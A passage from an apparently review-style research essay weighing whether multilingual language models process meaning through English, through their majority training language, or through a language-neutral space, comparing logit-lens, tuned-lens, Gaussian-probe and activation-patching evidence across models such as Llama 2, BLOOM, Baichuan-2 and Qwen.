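Zhong and colleagues ranked the similarity of the four languages by judgement rather than measurement. They treated two pairs as close: French and English, which share an alphabet and many words, and Chinese and Japanese, which share characters and many words written with them. Chinese and Japanese belong to different language families and have very different grammar, so similarity in this experiment may mean little more than overlap in writing and vocabulary.

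The choice of words increases that overlap. The preprint used two-character Japanese words, which often have close Chinese counterparts. For example, 原則 and 原则 both mean "principle" and count as different words, but they share a first character, and their second characters are two forms of the same character. If a tokenizer splits both words into characters, the first factor in both scores is the probability of 原. As the model approaches the correct Chinese answer, the rising probability of 原 also raises the Japanese word's score. This could exaggerate the effect of a Chinese target in later layers. It can't explain cases such as 準備, which is a single token in LLM-jp-3. But the tokenizer may favour Japanese there too, because the model has to begin the Chinese answer 准备 with a single byte of its first character.

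Later work on other models shows that script matters, though probably not on its own. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, looked for neurons that respond mainly to one language. When they rewrote Hindi and other languages in Latin letters, a largely different set of neurons responded. Its overlap with the set for the original script was typically below 0.3, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical sets). Its overlap with the set for English was near zero, even though English uses the same alphabet.

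Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, found more overlap between scripts in Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Karne studied Google's Gemma models with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state into features. The same sentence in the two scripts had a feature overlap of 0.58 on the same scale, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. The two papers' results are compatible because Karne counted all active features, while Verma and colleagues counted only the neurons tied to a language. Much of a sentence's meaning may carry over between scripts even though the signals of its language do not. The nearest-language view is about those signals, so the difference between scripts is still a problem for it.

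Latin letters that the lens finds in a middle layer are not always a sign of English. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) had models convert Malayalam words into scripts such as Devanagari and Arabic. Pieces of the words in Latin spelling appeared in the upper layers before the final script did, and these pieces spelled out the sound of the Malayalam word.

Comparing languages with the same script removes one of these problems. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* compared 400,000 sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French versions. In the small model Llama 3.2 1B, the Spanish and Portuguese hidden states were much closer to each other than to the French ones. Shared vocabulary could still explain this, because up to 85% of Spanish and Portuguese words have a common origin. The comparison also measures only distances between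 languages, not whether one serves as a latent language for another.

The translation experiment covers too narrow a range of languages to settle the matter. Arabic, which is distant from all the others, would have shown what happens when no available language is near, but Zhong and colleagues left it out of the translation grid. Their Chinese models behaved much like the Japanese ones, but that result reuses the same two close pairs. Their French results are less reliable because some of the English test words are also French words. A Japanese model writing Korean would be more informative, because Korean resembles Japanese in grammar and shares much of its Chinese-derived vocabulary but has its own script.

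The apparent effect of similarity might instead come from how often languages appear together in the training text. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that models pass through shared intermediate tokens when the source and target languages rarely occur together. If so, the intermediate language could be one that often appears alongside both, whether or not it resembles them. The two explanations may be hard to separate for Chinese and Japanese, which share characters and have a long history of contact, and so are also likely to appear together in text.

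## The view that the shared space belongs to no language

The first two views both imply that the middle layers lean towards at least one language. A third view is that these layers represent meanings in a form common to all the languages and not based on any one of them. Training on more French text would then help a model convert French into the shared form and back, but wouldn't make the shared form more French. The logit lens would show "flower" in these layers only because the English word happens to be the closest match.

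The usual example is BLOOM, where Wu and colleagues found a shared space but no leading language. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) compared BLOOM with Llama 2 on factual questions. English dominated Llama 2's middle-to-upper layers, while BLOOM's contained a mix of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages. Within each model, the mix of languages was similar whatever language the question was in. *Lost in Multilinguality* concludes that models have a concept space of their own, not necessarily aligned with any language. That describes BLOOM well, but the Llama 2 result fits an English anchor at least as well.

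### Comparing regions instead of words

Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tested whether models convert other languages into the most common one. Because the logit lens works poorly on BLOOM, they looked at where hidden states lie instead of decoding them. They used BLOOM-1.7B and mGPT, two small models with 24 layers each. mGPT has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on Wikipedia and web pages in 61 languages, according to Shliazhko, Fenogenova and colleagues (2022) in *mGPT*.

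The test text was the same 100 sentences in Arabic, Czech, English, French, Hindi, Icelandic, Indonesian, Portuguese and Spanish. Czech and Icelandic are in neither model's training data. For each layer, the method works as follows:

1. Record a hidden state for every word, averaging over its tokens if the tokenizer splits it.
2. Pool the states from all nine languages and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the states vary most. Keep enough directions to account for 98% of the variance.
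3. Describe each language's states by a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with a centre μ (the average state) and a spread Σ (the covariance matrix). The nine clouds together form a Gaussian mixture model.
4. For each word, calculate the probability that its state h belongs to the cloud of language T. With equal priors, this is the density of T's cloud at h divided by the sum of all nine densities:

P(T | h) = N(h; μ_T, Σ_T) / Σ_L N(h; μ_L, Σ_L)

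The dominance of T over a source language S is the average of this probability over the n words of S:

P(T | S) = (1/n) × [P(T | h₁) + … + P(T | hₙ)]

Averaging P(T | S) over the eight other languages gives T's overall dominance score in that layer.

Suppose that only one direction is left after step 2. The English cloud is centred at 0 and the French cloud at 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1 (invented numbers). Three French words at 0.5, 2 and 3.5 have probabilities of 0.73, 0.12 and 0.01 of belonging to the English cloud. The dominance of English over French is the mean of these probabilities, 0.29. If the dominance of English over a third, more distant language were 0.05, the overall score for English would be the mean of the two dominance values, 0.17.

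A score near 0 means that almost none of the other languages' words fall inside T's region, and a score near 1 means that nearly all of them do. If the nine languages' clouds were identical, every probability would be 1/9 and every language would score 0.11.

### Results for mGPT and BLOOM

In the first and last layers of both models, the scores were close to 0, so the languages had separate regions. The regions overlapped in layers 3 to 14 of mGPT and 5 to 18 of BLOOM. The table gives the percentage of each language's words that the method assigned to the correct language across those layers, and the dominance scores at layer 10:

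| Language | mGPT, correct | mGPT, dominance | BLOOM, correct | BLOOM, dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.1% | 0.10 | 43.7% | 0.10 |
| French | 63.5% | 0.12 | 66.5% | 0.11 |
| Spanish | 43.2% | 0.11 | 41.0% | 0.11 |
| Portuguese | 51.4% | 0.12 | 41.7% | 0.12 |
| Arabic | 56.2% | 0.10 | 41.8% | 0.10 |
| Hindi | 93.2% | 0.15 | 80.2% | 0.13 |
| Indonesian | 49.6% | 0.10 | 42.1% | 0.09 |
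| Czech | 48.2% | 0.08 | 50.6% | 0.07 |
| Icelandic | 57.9% | 0.07 | 84.0% | 0.07 |

On average, the method assigned 57% of words to the correct language in mGPT and 55% in BLOOM, and the correct language was the most common assignment for all nine languages. The method assigned at most 4.8% of any other language's words to English. If the shared space in these models were centered on English, that share should have been far higher.

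Most of the errors went to Hindi and French, although Shani and Basirat describe them as spread over all the languages. In BLOOM, the two together received 53% of the English words, more than English itself did. French is one of BLOOM's larger languages, but Hindi makes up much less of the corpus than English, so corpus share doesn't explain the pattern. Shani and Basirat suggest that Hindi punctuation or the way tokenizers split Hindi words may be responsible. Or the Hindi cloud may be unusually wide. A wide cloud picks up outlying words from every other language because its density falls off more slowly with distance.

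They read a score of 0.1 as meaning that each language dominates about 10% of the words in the others. But 0.1 is also close to the 0.11 that nine identical clouds would give. A word's nine probabilities add up to 1, so the scores in the table imply that its own language received an average probability of about 0.16 in mGPT and 0.20 in BLOOM. The correct language therefore often ranked first by only a small margin. The result is good evidence that no language dominates, but it also suggests that the clouds overlap heavily. Some of the overlap may come from step 2, because Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, found that this step can discard most of the information about language in BLOOM models of this size.

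Shani and Basirat also looked at words that were at least ten times as likely to belong to another language as to their own. Most were punctuation marks and proper names. The English and French nouns among them were mainly loanwords such as *club* and related words such as *decade* and *décennie*. Shared spelling seems to explain these better than translation through a dominant language does.

### Neurons that every language needs

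Overlapping regions don't show that a model uses the same machinery for different languages. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, looked for such machinery in 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They define a neuron as one row or column of a parameter matrix. A neuron N is related to a language if switching it off changes the model's output vector by at least a threshold σ for every test sentence x in that language:

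‖model(x) − model without N(x)‖ ≥ σ

The researchers used 1,000 sentences in each of six languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Thai and Swahili. They counted a neuron as shared if it was related to all six. They called a language's remaining related neurons "exclusive", even if those neurons were also related to four other languages. Each group made up roughly 0.3% of a model's neurons. Switching off the same number of random neurons barely affected the model, but switching off either group badly damaged its predictions.

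To compare the groups, Chen and colleagues divided the rise in perplexity by the number of neurons they had switched off:

importance = (rise per shared neuron) / (rise per exclusive neuron)

In the older Qwen1.5 models, the two kinds of neuron mattered about equally. In Qwen2.5, released later in 2024, losing the shared neurons often did several orders of magnitude more damage than losing the exclusive ones, in all six languages. The ratio of shared to exclusive neurons also rose from one generation to the next, as did scores on multilingual tests. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the emergence of "abstract thought" that isn't tied to a language.

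The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that newer models depend heavily on a few parameters, whatever the language. Some of these parameters may handle tasks that any text requires, such as tracking positions, and have little to do with meaning. The method also doesn't examine what a shared neuron adds to the hidden state. A neuron that moves every state towards an English word would count as shared if all six languages relied on it. The frequency argument predicts such neurons in an English-dominant model, so shared neurons are compatible with an English anchor.

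### Changing the concept without changing the language

Activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes, gives more direct evidence about meaning. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) took a state from Llama 2 7B while it translated "book" from German to Italian, and inserted it at the last position of a prompt that translated "lemon" from French to Chinese. With patches up to layer 11, the model still produced the Chinese for "lemon". With patches at layers 12 to 16 it produced *limone*, the Italian for "lemon", and with patches at later layers *libro*, the Italian for "book". So the output language could change before the concept did. The researchers then averaged the states for "book" over five pairs of languages and inserted the average at the word to be translated. The model produced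 the Chinese for "book" with a higher probability than when the state came from a single pair. If each language had its own incompatible version of the concept, averaging should have made the output worse. Averaging also helped in six other models, including the multilingual Aya 23.

This makes translation through English words less likely, even in a model whose middle layers decode to English, but it doesn't rule out an English anchor. Suppose every state consists of a concept, a part specific to its language, and a slight bias towards English that all states share. Averaging the states across languages would weaken the language-specific parts but leave the shared bias unchanged.

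Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, come closer to testing this. They patched concepts into 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, whose training text was 50% English for the first 90% of training and 32.5% after that. One set of concept states came from an English copying task, and the other was an average over languages other than English. If the shared space were essentially English, the English states should work better. They did at first when the output was English, but the average worked as well or better when the output was Chinese or Russian. The comparison favours the average somewhat, because averaging over many prompts also removes noise.

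Corpus share still had an effect in EuroLLM. Patching improved English output most, then Chinese (3–4% of the training text), then Russian (2–3%). Körner and colleagues suggest that this order reflects how well each language is aligned with the shared space. On the no-language view, corpus share affects that alignment, but three output languages are too few to separate its effect from that of other differences, such as Russian's complex word endings.

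### The reply from corpus share

Neither of Shani and Basirat's models is a good test of the anchor view, because neither is nearly as English-heavy as Llama 2. If a language needs a large lead in the training data to become the anchor, we should expect weak dominance in both models even if corpus share determines the anchor. The nine test languages also did not include Russian, one of the two most prominent languages in mGPT's training text, or Chinese, the second most common in BLOOM's. The experiment therefore could not have shown whether Russian anchored mGPT or Chinese strongly influenced BLOOM. An older measure did find several dominant languages in the largest BLOOM model, including English and Chinese, and *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) attributes this to the multilingual corpus.

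More recent patching results also suggest that English has a special position. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, selected passages that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last hidden state from the good run into the bad one. In Gemma 3, a model with 34 layers, patching at layers 15 and 16 switched the output to English. A state from an unrelated passage worked just as well, so the switch didn't depend on the content. Content began to transfer only at layer 17, and the output switched to most other target languages only at layers 22 to 24. Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1 followed the same order. Qian and Scherrer call the early signal an English default. However, the good runs in this comparison were translations into English, and other well-resourced languages in Latin script switched about as early. The experiment shows that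 models settle on some output languages in earlier layers than others, but not that a translation into Ukrainian passes through English.

A shared space with no single anchor language can still depend on the mix of languages that produced it, so it may not be completely neutral. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained only on English with models trained on English and one other language. It aligned the models' representations and still found that the second language changed where English concepts lay. For example, "wedding dress" might lie nearer to red or to white depending on that language. In all 32 comparisons, the differences were larger than those between English-only models.

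The two views differ most clearly on whether the anchor changes with the majority language. Suppose two models have the same design, tokenizer and amount of training text, but one corpus is 90% English and the other is 90% Spanish. If corpus share determines the anchor, French and Hindi words should fall into the English region in the first model and the Spanish region in the second. If the space belongs to no language, neither model should place them in its majority language's region. Testing models trained without any English would be a further check.

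Bayazit and colleagues made a rough version of this comparison by fitting one Gaussian per language to the states of several larger models. When Llama 2's states fell into the region of a language other than the prompt's, that language was sometimes English. In Apertus, a much more multilingual model, it was almost never English. Corpus share predicts a difference in this direction. But in OLMo-2, another model trained mainly on English, the languages kept separate regions through almost all the layers, and states seldom fell clearly into the region of a language other than the prompt's. So a large English share doesn't seem to be enough to draw other languages into the English region, at least by this measure.

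## The view that the answer depends on the measuring method

Most of the evidence for an English anchor comes from the logit lens, while Shani and Basirat based their case against a dominant language on the positions of hidden states. Part of the disagreement could therefore come from the difference in methods. Bayazit and colleagues tested this by applying both kinds of method to the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. They found that the methods often gave different latent languages for the same state, and therefore argue that any claim about a model's internal language depends on the method used.

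Nobody can observe a latent language directly. A method for inferring one, called a probe, takes a hidden state h and gives each candidate language ℓ a probability q(ℓ). This probability is an estimate, and there is no known correct answer to check it against.

### Three probes and three measures

Bayazit and colleagues compared these probes:

- The raw logit lens is a decoding-based probe, which infers the language from tokens read out of the hidden state.
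- The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed, is also decoding-based but corrects the state first.
- The Gaussian mixture is a representation-based probe, which infers the language from where the state lies. It is the method that Shani and Basirat used.

Leaving out the model's usual rescaling, the tuned lens is

p = softmax(W_U (A h + b))

where A is a matrix and b a vector, both learned separately for each layer. Researchers leave the model unchanged and adjust A and b until p is as close as possible to the model's own final prediction.

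Both lenses produce tokens, which researchers still have to assign to languages. For translation prompts, Bayazit and colleagues added up the probability of every token that could begin the correct answer in each language. Ordinary text has no single correct answer, so they decoded short continuations from each layer and ran a language identifier on them. Each label had to come from a list of candidate languages, even when a middle layer produced fragments that were hard to interpret.

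They summarised the results with three main measures:

- Dominance is the highest probability that a probe gives to any language, D = max q(ℓ). It shows how strongly one language leads, whichever language it is. Shani and Basirat's dominance score is a different quantity.
- Pivot rate is the share of prompts for which the leading language differs from the language of the task, such as the language of a question.
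- Agreement is the share of prompts for which two probes give the same leading language.

Here is an invented example for one French prompt:

| Probe | English | French | Spanish | Dominance | Pivot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit lens | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 | Yes, to English |
| Tuned lens | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.75 | No |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Yes, to Spanish |

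The raw lens and the Gaussian probe both show a pivot with the same dominance, but they identify different languages as the pivot. Two studies with similar pivot rates may therefore have found different languages.

### How much English each probe finds

On translation prompts that involved no English, the raw lens showed less English in Aya-23 8B than in Llama 2 7B, and less still in Apertus 8B, where the target language also became dominant earlier. The models that showed less English scored higher on INCLUDE, a multilingual set of exam questions. Llama 2 scored 27.7%, Aya-23 scored 40.1% and Apertus scored 53.1%.

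The corpus-share view would predict this order if the stronger multilingual models had trained on proportionally less English. But Bayazit and colleagues ranked the models by ability because full training mixtures were not available for all of them. A model can also do well in many languages because it trained on more text overall.

The probes differed more on open-ended text. Bayazit and colleagues used 882 INCLUDE questions in ten languages other than English, but kept English as a candidate. In the second half of the layers, the raw lens gave English considerably more probability than on the translation prompts, while the tuned lens and the Gaussian probe favoured the language of the question. This difference was largest for models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1. Between 50% and 75% of the way through that model, the raw lens still gave English substantial probability,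 while the Gaussian probe already favoured the question's language.

This matters for the earlier evidence because Wu and colleagues used the raw lens when they found English in the middle layers of Llama-3. But not all other methods contradict their finding. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* reached a similar result from the positions of hidden states.

The point in the model where the language changes also depends on the method. Under the Gaussian probe, dominance in Llama 2 and Aya-23 fell sharply near the start and recovered through the middle and late layers. In Apertus, it stayed low until late in the model. The lens readings generally changed much later.

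A model's multilingual ability doesn't predict these patterns. OLMo-2, whose languages keep separate regions, scored 33.8% on INCLUDE, between Llama 2 and Aya-23, which both showed the early fall in dominance. Aya-23 had a temporary rise in pivots to English, even though it scored higher than Llama 2.

The number of candidate languages affected the results, but the subject of the questions made little difference. With 21 candidates instead of nine, dominance was generally lower and the pivot rate higher, because the probability was spread over more languages. If one study reports a pivot rate of 30% and another reports 50%, the difference might come only from the lengths of their candidate lists.

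### During pretraining and after instruction tuning

If a probe measures something real about a model, its readings should change in an orderly way as the model learns. Bayazit and colleagues tested this on ten checkpoints each of OLMo-2 7B and Apertus 8B, spanning about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. They counted only confident pivots, in which the leading language had a probability of at least 0.6, to exclude near-ties.

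Under the Gaussian probe, dominance in OLMo-2 was high and stable from the first checkpoint, and confident pivots were rare. Under the raw lens, dominance rose over the first 20% to 30% of the period, and confident pivots were moderately common and slowly increased. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of different languages separate early in an English-heavy model, while the route from those states to output tokens stays biased toward English. In Apertus, the results from both probes changed sharply between about 20% and 40% of the period, and dominance in the late layers then reached about 0.9.

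Most of the changes in both models were in the late layers. The readings changed in an orderly way, but the two probes rarely agreed on the leading language at any stage. Agreement was especially low in Apertus, although both probes gave English little probability in the finished model. Two probes can both give English a low probability and still rank different languages first. Two models are too few to show whether the contrast between them comes from the amount of English or from something else in their training.

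Bayazit and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model to follow requests, changed the readings much less, with little systematic shift. They had expected it to make the readings more English, because instruction data is often less multilingual than pretraining data.

Two other results fit this finding. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that a lens trained on the base model LLaMA 13B worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it. Holmström and colleagues found only modest changes after instruction tuning in the 7.1B version of BLOOM and in Qwen3 8B. But in the smallest BLOOM, the share of tokens that a Gaussian probe assigned to the wrong language rose from 21% to 84%. So the stability that Bayazit and colleagues found at 7 to 9 billion parameters may not extend to much smaller models.

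### The raw lens and the missing layers

Each layer adds an update to the hidden state, so reading a middle layer with the raw logit lens is equivalent to setting all later updates to zero. Those updates may add roughly the same vector u on every prompt instead of averaging out to zero, in which case the lens omits W_w · u from the score of every token w. If this term is 1.5 higher for 花 than for "flower" (an invented number), the raw lens overstates the odds of "flower" against 花 by a factor of about 4.5 on every prompt. The tuned lens can correct for this with its vector b, and its matrix A can correct for the fact that the directions with the most variation differ between layers.

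Belrose and colleagues measured how far the raw lens favours some tokens over others. They compared its average prediction over a large amount of text with the average of the model's final predictions. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the difference was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by only 0.0068 bits. The measure covers all tokens, so it doesn't show that the lens favours English words in particular.

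In more than half the layers of BLOOM and the small model OPT-125M, the raw lens often gave the input token itself as the most likely next token. A study of latent language would count such a token towards the language of the prompt. Gurgurov and colleagues used only the last ten layers of their models to avoid the least reliable readings, and they treated these results as a sign of what can be decoded, not as direct evidence of cause.

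### The tuned lens and the final answer

Wendler and colleagues decided against using the tuned lens in their Llama 2 experiments. The lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, which was not English in their prompts. They argued that this training would "optimize away" the signal they wanted to measure.

A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose a hidden state consists of a part for the meaning and a part for the languages of the prompt. Under the raw lens, the meaning gives "flower" a score of 10 and 花 a score of 5, and a weak signal that the answer should be Chinese adds 1 to 花, so "flower" leads by 10 to 6. The model's final answer is 花, so training the lens to match it can give the language signal more weight. If A makes that signal six times as strong, 花 wins by 11 to 10, and the same hidden state now appears to be in Chinese instead of English. Bayazit and colleagues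 acknowledge that their tuned lens may partly have this effect.

The text used to train the lens matters too. Bayazit and colleagues balanced theirs across 27 languages, so English made up only about 4% of it. A lens trained on this text could learn to score English words lower in general, which would also reduce the amount of English it finds.

*Indic-TunedLens* (Panchal, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the opposite bias, using Sarvam-1, a model for Indian languages. On a Hindi exam question about monopolies, the standard tuned lens, developed for English-centred models, gave irregular predictions biased towards English tokens. A lens trained on eleven languages, ten of them Indian, increasingly produced meaningful Hindi words. Panchal and colleagues conclude that the standard lens misreads the model. But the Hindi words could also come from the new lens's training, and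 one question isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Across the Indian languages, the new lens matched the model's final token only about 3% to 6% of the time in the middle layers.

The tuned lens picks up information that the model uses. When Belrose and colleagues removed individual directions from hidden states at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that affected the lens's output most also tended to affect the model's output most, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The lens is therefore good for finding out what an intermediate state reveals about the final prediction, but less suitable for finding an intermediate language that differs from the final one.

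### Failures of the Gaussian probe

The Gaussian probe is biased toward the language of the prompt, because researchers fit each cloud to the states that prompts in that language produce. Suppose every state in a French text consists of an English-like concept and a small French marker. The markers alone could keep the French and English clouds apart, and the probe would then label the states French. So a French reading shows that the state still contains a trace of the input language, but not that French words best describe the rest of the state.

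Keeping only the directions that account for 98% of the variance, as Bayazit and colleagues also did, causes a more serious problem. In many models, a few directions have enormous variance, so this step can discard nearly everything else.

Holmström and colleagues studied the effect in 21 base models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. For each token in ten languages, they checked whether the Gaussian probe found another language more likely than the token's own. The share of such tokens is in effect a pivot rate, counted token by token. They compared it with a measure of overlap that uses the full hidden state: for each token, it finds the five nearest states and checks how many other languages they come from. They also trained each model on five tasks in English and tested it in other languages, which gave a transfer score. The table shows six of the models, with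 the first three columns taken at peak layers:

| Model | Tokens assigned to another language | Directions kept | Neighbour overlap | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 560M | 21% | 20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 79% | 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90% | 2 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 89% | 2 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| XGLM 4.5B | 3% | 1,702 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| OPT 6.7B | 3% | 3,477 | 0.15 | 0.41 |

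In Qwen3 8B, the probe kept 2 of 4,096 directions. A simple classifier could not identify the language from those two directions better than chance, but was right 96% to 99% of the time using the discarded ones. Random assignment among ten languages would put 90% of tokens in the wrong language, the same figure as in the table. The high score is therefore almost no evidence of whether the languages share a space.

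The Gaussian probe failed in the opposite way on XGLM, a multilingual model whose variance is spread over many directions. It assigned almost every token to the token's own language, so XGLM got the same score as OPT, which was trained mostly on English. But XGLM transferred skills between languages much better than OPT, and its neighbour overlap was about three times as high. The Gaussian score did not reflect this difference because hidden states can be identifiable by language even when states with similar meanings lie close together. In every layer of all 21 models, a classifier using the full hidden state identified the language at least 96% of the time.

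Neighbour overlap had a rank correlation of 0.90 with transfer across the 21 models, compared with 0.52 for the Gaussian score. It was also the only one of four measures still linked to transfer after Holmström and colleagues controlled for model size, family and task. But it can't replace a latent-language probe, because it measures how much languages mix rather than which one dominates.

None of these 21 models is among the 12 that Bayazit and colleagues used, so it is unclear how much the same failures affect their results. OLMo-2's separate regions might partly reflect variance spread over many directions, as in OPT, and the low Gaussian dominance in much of Apertus might partly reflect a collapse into a few directions. Reporting how many directions the probe kept at each layer would help settle both questions.

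Similar distortions affect research on code models. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* found that in one model, a programming language's similarity to English descriptions depended largely on the length of its programs, with a correlation of up to 0.96. After controlling for length and for the direction that all internal states share, it found no single central programming language. Different languages ranked highest depending on whether the comparison was with other code or with English.

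### Comparisons that survive

Interventions partially check all three probes by testing whether changing a state changes the output. Qian and Scherrer found that probes and interventions can disagree. They produced the early switch to English in Gemma 3 by replacing the whole state, but not by changing selected features of a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's top 50 features captured only about half of the direction responsible for the switch.

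The difference between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, or between Ukrainian and Russian, showed the reverse pattern around layer 24. The features captured more than 90% of the difference, yet replacing the whole state switched only 6% to 7% of the outputs. A language signal can therefore be easy to read at a position where changing it has little effect. Qian and Scherrer changed only the last position of the prompt, so the signal may matter at other positions. Their logit-lens readings broadly supported the order of layers found in the interventions, which is some evidence in favour of the raw lens.

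Bayazit and colleagues did not run interventions, and they say that their work "cannot adjudicate which (if any) best reflects internal computation". A claim that Llama-3.1 uses English in its middle layers therefore means little unless it names the probe. Comparing models with the same probe is more informative, because a bias that affects both models in the same way largely cancels out. In the best example, both the raw lens and the Gaussian probe found more English in Llama 2 than in Apertus. The two probes have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to have both produced this difference by accident.

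Even this kind of comparison can fail if the probe behaves differently in the two models, as the Gaussian probe does in BLOOM and XGLM. The safest comparisons are between models that have the same design, size and tokenizer and differ only in their training text.

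## Models trained from scratch largely on Chinese

If each language's share of the training data determines which one a model uses internally, a model trained mostly on Chinese should decode to Chinese in its middle layers even when it reads and writes English. Wu and colleagues found this in the 7B version of Baichuan-2, which they describe as Chinese-dominant. But Zhong and colleagues classify the 13B version as balanced, and note that its developer has not disclosed how much of the training text was in English or Chinese.

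The interpretation depends on those missing figures. If most of the corpus was Chinese, the anchor view predicts the result. If the split was about even, neither language should have led, and the result would need another explanation.

### Chinese developers and Chinese text

A model from a Chinese company was not necessarily trained mostly on Chinese text, and descriptions of such models are often too vague to show whether it was. For example, *Getting More from Less* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) states that a "significant portion" of the training data for Alibaba's Qwen is in English and Chinese. The paper concludes that Qwen is not English-centric, but it doesn't give either language's share of the data.

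One model, CT-LLM, does have a documented Chinese majority in its training data. *Chinese Tiny LLM* (2024) describes it as a 2-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 1,200 billion tokens: 800 billion Chinese, 300 billion English and 100 billion code. Chinese was 67% of the corpus, or 73% without the code. There is no known test of CT-LLM's latent language, so the prediction still seems untested on a model with a documented Chinese majority.

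A high percentage of Chinese can also describe only the last part of a model's training. MOSS, a 16-billion-parameter model, was built from CodeGen, an existing model for program code. Its developers added 100 billion tokens of Chinese and 20 billion of English, according to *An Empirical Study of Instruction-tuning Large Language Models in Chinese* (2023), so the added text was 83% Chinese. The total training data came to about 700 billion words, so Chinese made up only about a seventh of the whole, if the token and word counts are comparable.

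### Baichuan-2 on translation prompts

Like most of the balanced models that Zhong and colleagues tested, Baichuan-2 13B decoded to its specialised language, Chinese, on cloze prompts. This fits a Chinese anchor, but the prompt and answer were both in Chinese, so a model that worked in the language of its prompt would give the same result.

The translation prompts are more informative because some language pairs don't include Chinese. Zhong and colleagues used the same language pairs as for the Japanese models, but tracked the English and Chinese words and treated Japanese as the language close to Chinese.

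Baichuan-2 followed the same pattern as the Japanese models, with Chinese in place of Japanese. It also showed the "Probabilistic Cascade", which for French to Japanese would go from English to Chinese to Japanese.

If the model always used Chinese internally, Chinese would lead in the middle layers for every pair, including English to French, which is not what the results show. They fit better with a model that has both English and Chinese available and uses the nearer one. But these results are also available only as curves, and the characters that Chinese and Japanese share could raise the Chinese scores when Japanese is the target.

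Wu and colleagues found Chinese in the middle layers even for English text, which may seem to conflict with this. But the two studies used different sizes of the model and different prompts. One used Wikipedia sentences, and the other used single words after four solved examples. They also scored languages differently. Wu and colleagues assigned every token in the lens's output to a language, while Zhong and colleagues counted only the correct answer and its translations. If an English sentence made the middle layers decode to scattered Chinese tokens, none of which translated the next word, the first method would give Chinese a high score and the second would give it a score near zero. Applying both methods to the same model and prompts would show whether the findings really conflict.

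### Qwen

The evidence on Qwen covers several generations of models and is mixed. The earliest result comes from Zhang and colleagues, who were studying how training on translated questions improves a model's abilities in other languages. They applied the logit lens to Qwen1.5 and report in a single sentence that they found no English in its intermediate layers. They also plotted results for Mistral-7B, which they class as English-centric, on Chinese, Japanese and Russian prompts, and the English answer appeared before the answer in the target language.

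This contrast is in the direction corpus share predicts, if English made up a smaller share of Qwen1.5's training text than of Mistral's. But Zhang and colleagues give no figures for Qwen1.5 and don't say what they found in place of English. The middle layers could have decoded to Chinese, to a mixture of languages, or to meaningless symbols, as BLOOM's mostly did. Only the first would support a Chinese anchor.

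One of their training experiments is a weak, indirect test of which language Qwen1.5 uses internally. They trained models to translate Swahili and Hindi questions into either English or Chinese, then measured how well the models classified product reviews in 20 languages. If Qwen1.5 relied on Chinese internally, training on translation into Chinese might help it more than training on translation into English, and more than the same training helps Mistral.

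| Model | Before training | After translation into English | After translation into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 68.4% | 75.4% | 77.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.1% | 90.2% | 90.6% |

Chinese had an advantage of 1.6 percentage points for Qwen1.5 and 0.4 for Mistral. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, and Mistral had less room to improve. Zhang and colleagues also report both targets on these two models for only two source languages, Swahili and Hindi.

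Later versions of Qwen show more English internally. *LinguaMap* used the logit lens on Qwen-3-32B while the model answered exam questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. It took the top token at each layer for every position in the answer, joined the tokens into words and ran a language identifier on them. The early and middle layers leaned towards English, and the final layers moved towards the language of the question. *LinguaMap* found no English bias in BLOOM 7.1B using the same method.

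However, Qwen-3-32B often answered in the wrong language. When prompts were entirely in one language, only 45% of its answers to these questions were in the intended language, averaged over the five languages and English. When the instructions were in English and the question was in another language, this fell to 8%, although the model got more answers right. Some of the English in the middle layers may therefore come from the model answering in English. *LinguaMap* also used no Chinese prompts and compared other languages' hidden states only with those of English.

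Qian and Scherrer's patching experiment included Qwen3.5-9B, a base model with 32 layers. Patching at layer 18 switched 50% to 79% of the outputs to English, depending on the language pair, so a signal for English output already takes effect a little over halfway through this Chinese-developed model. But as with Gemma 3, the patched states came from translations into English. Showing that English has a special position in Qwen would require evidence that states from translations into Chinese take effect only in later layers.

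### Chinese tokens on an English question

A Japanese case study found signs of both languages in Qwen-3. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, compared three related models with 8 billion parameters:

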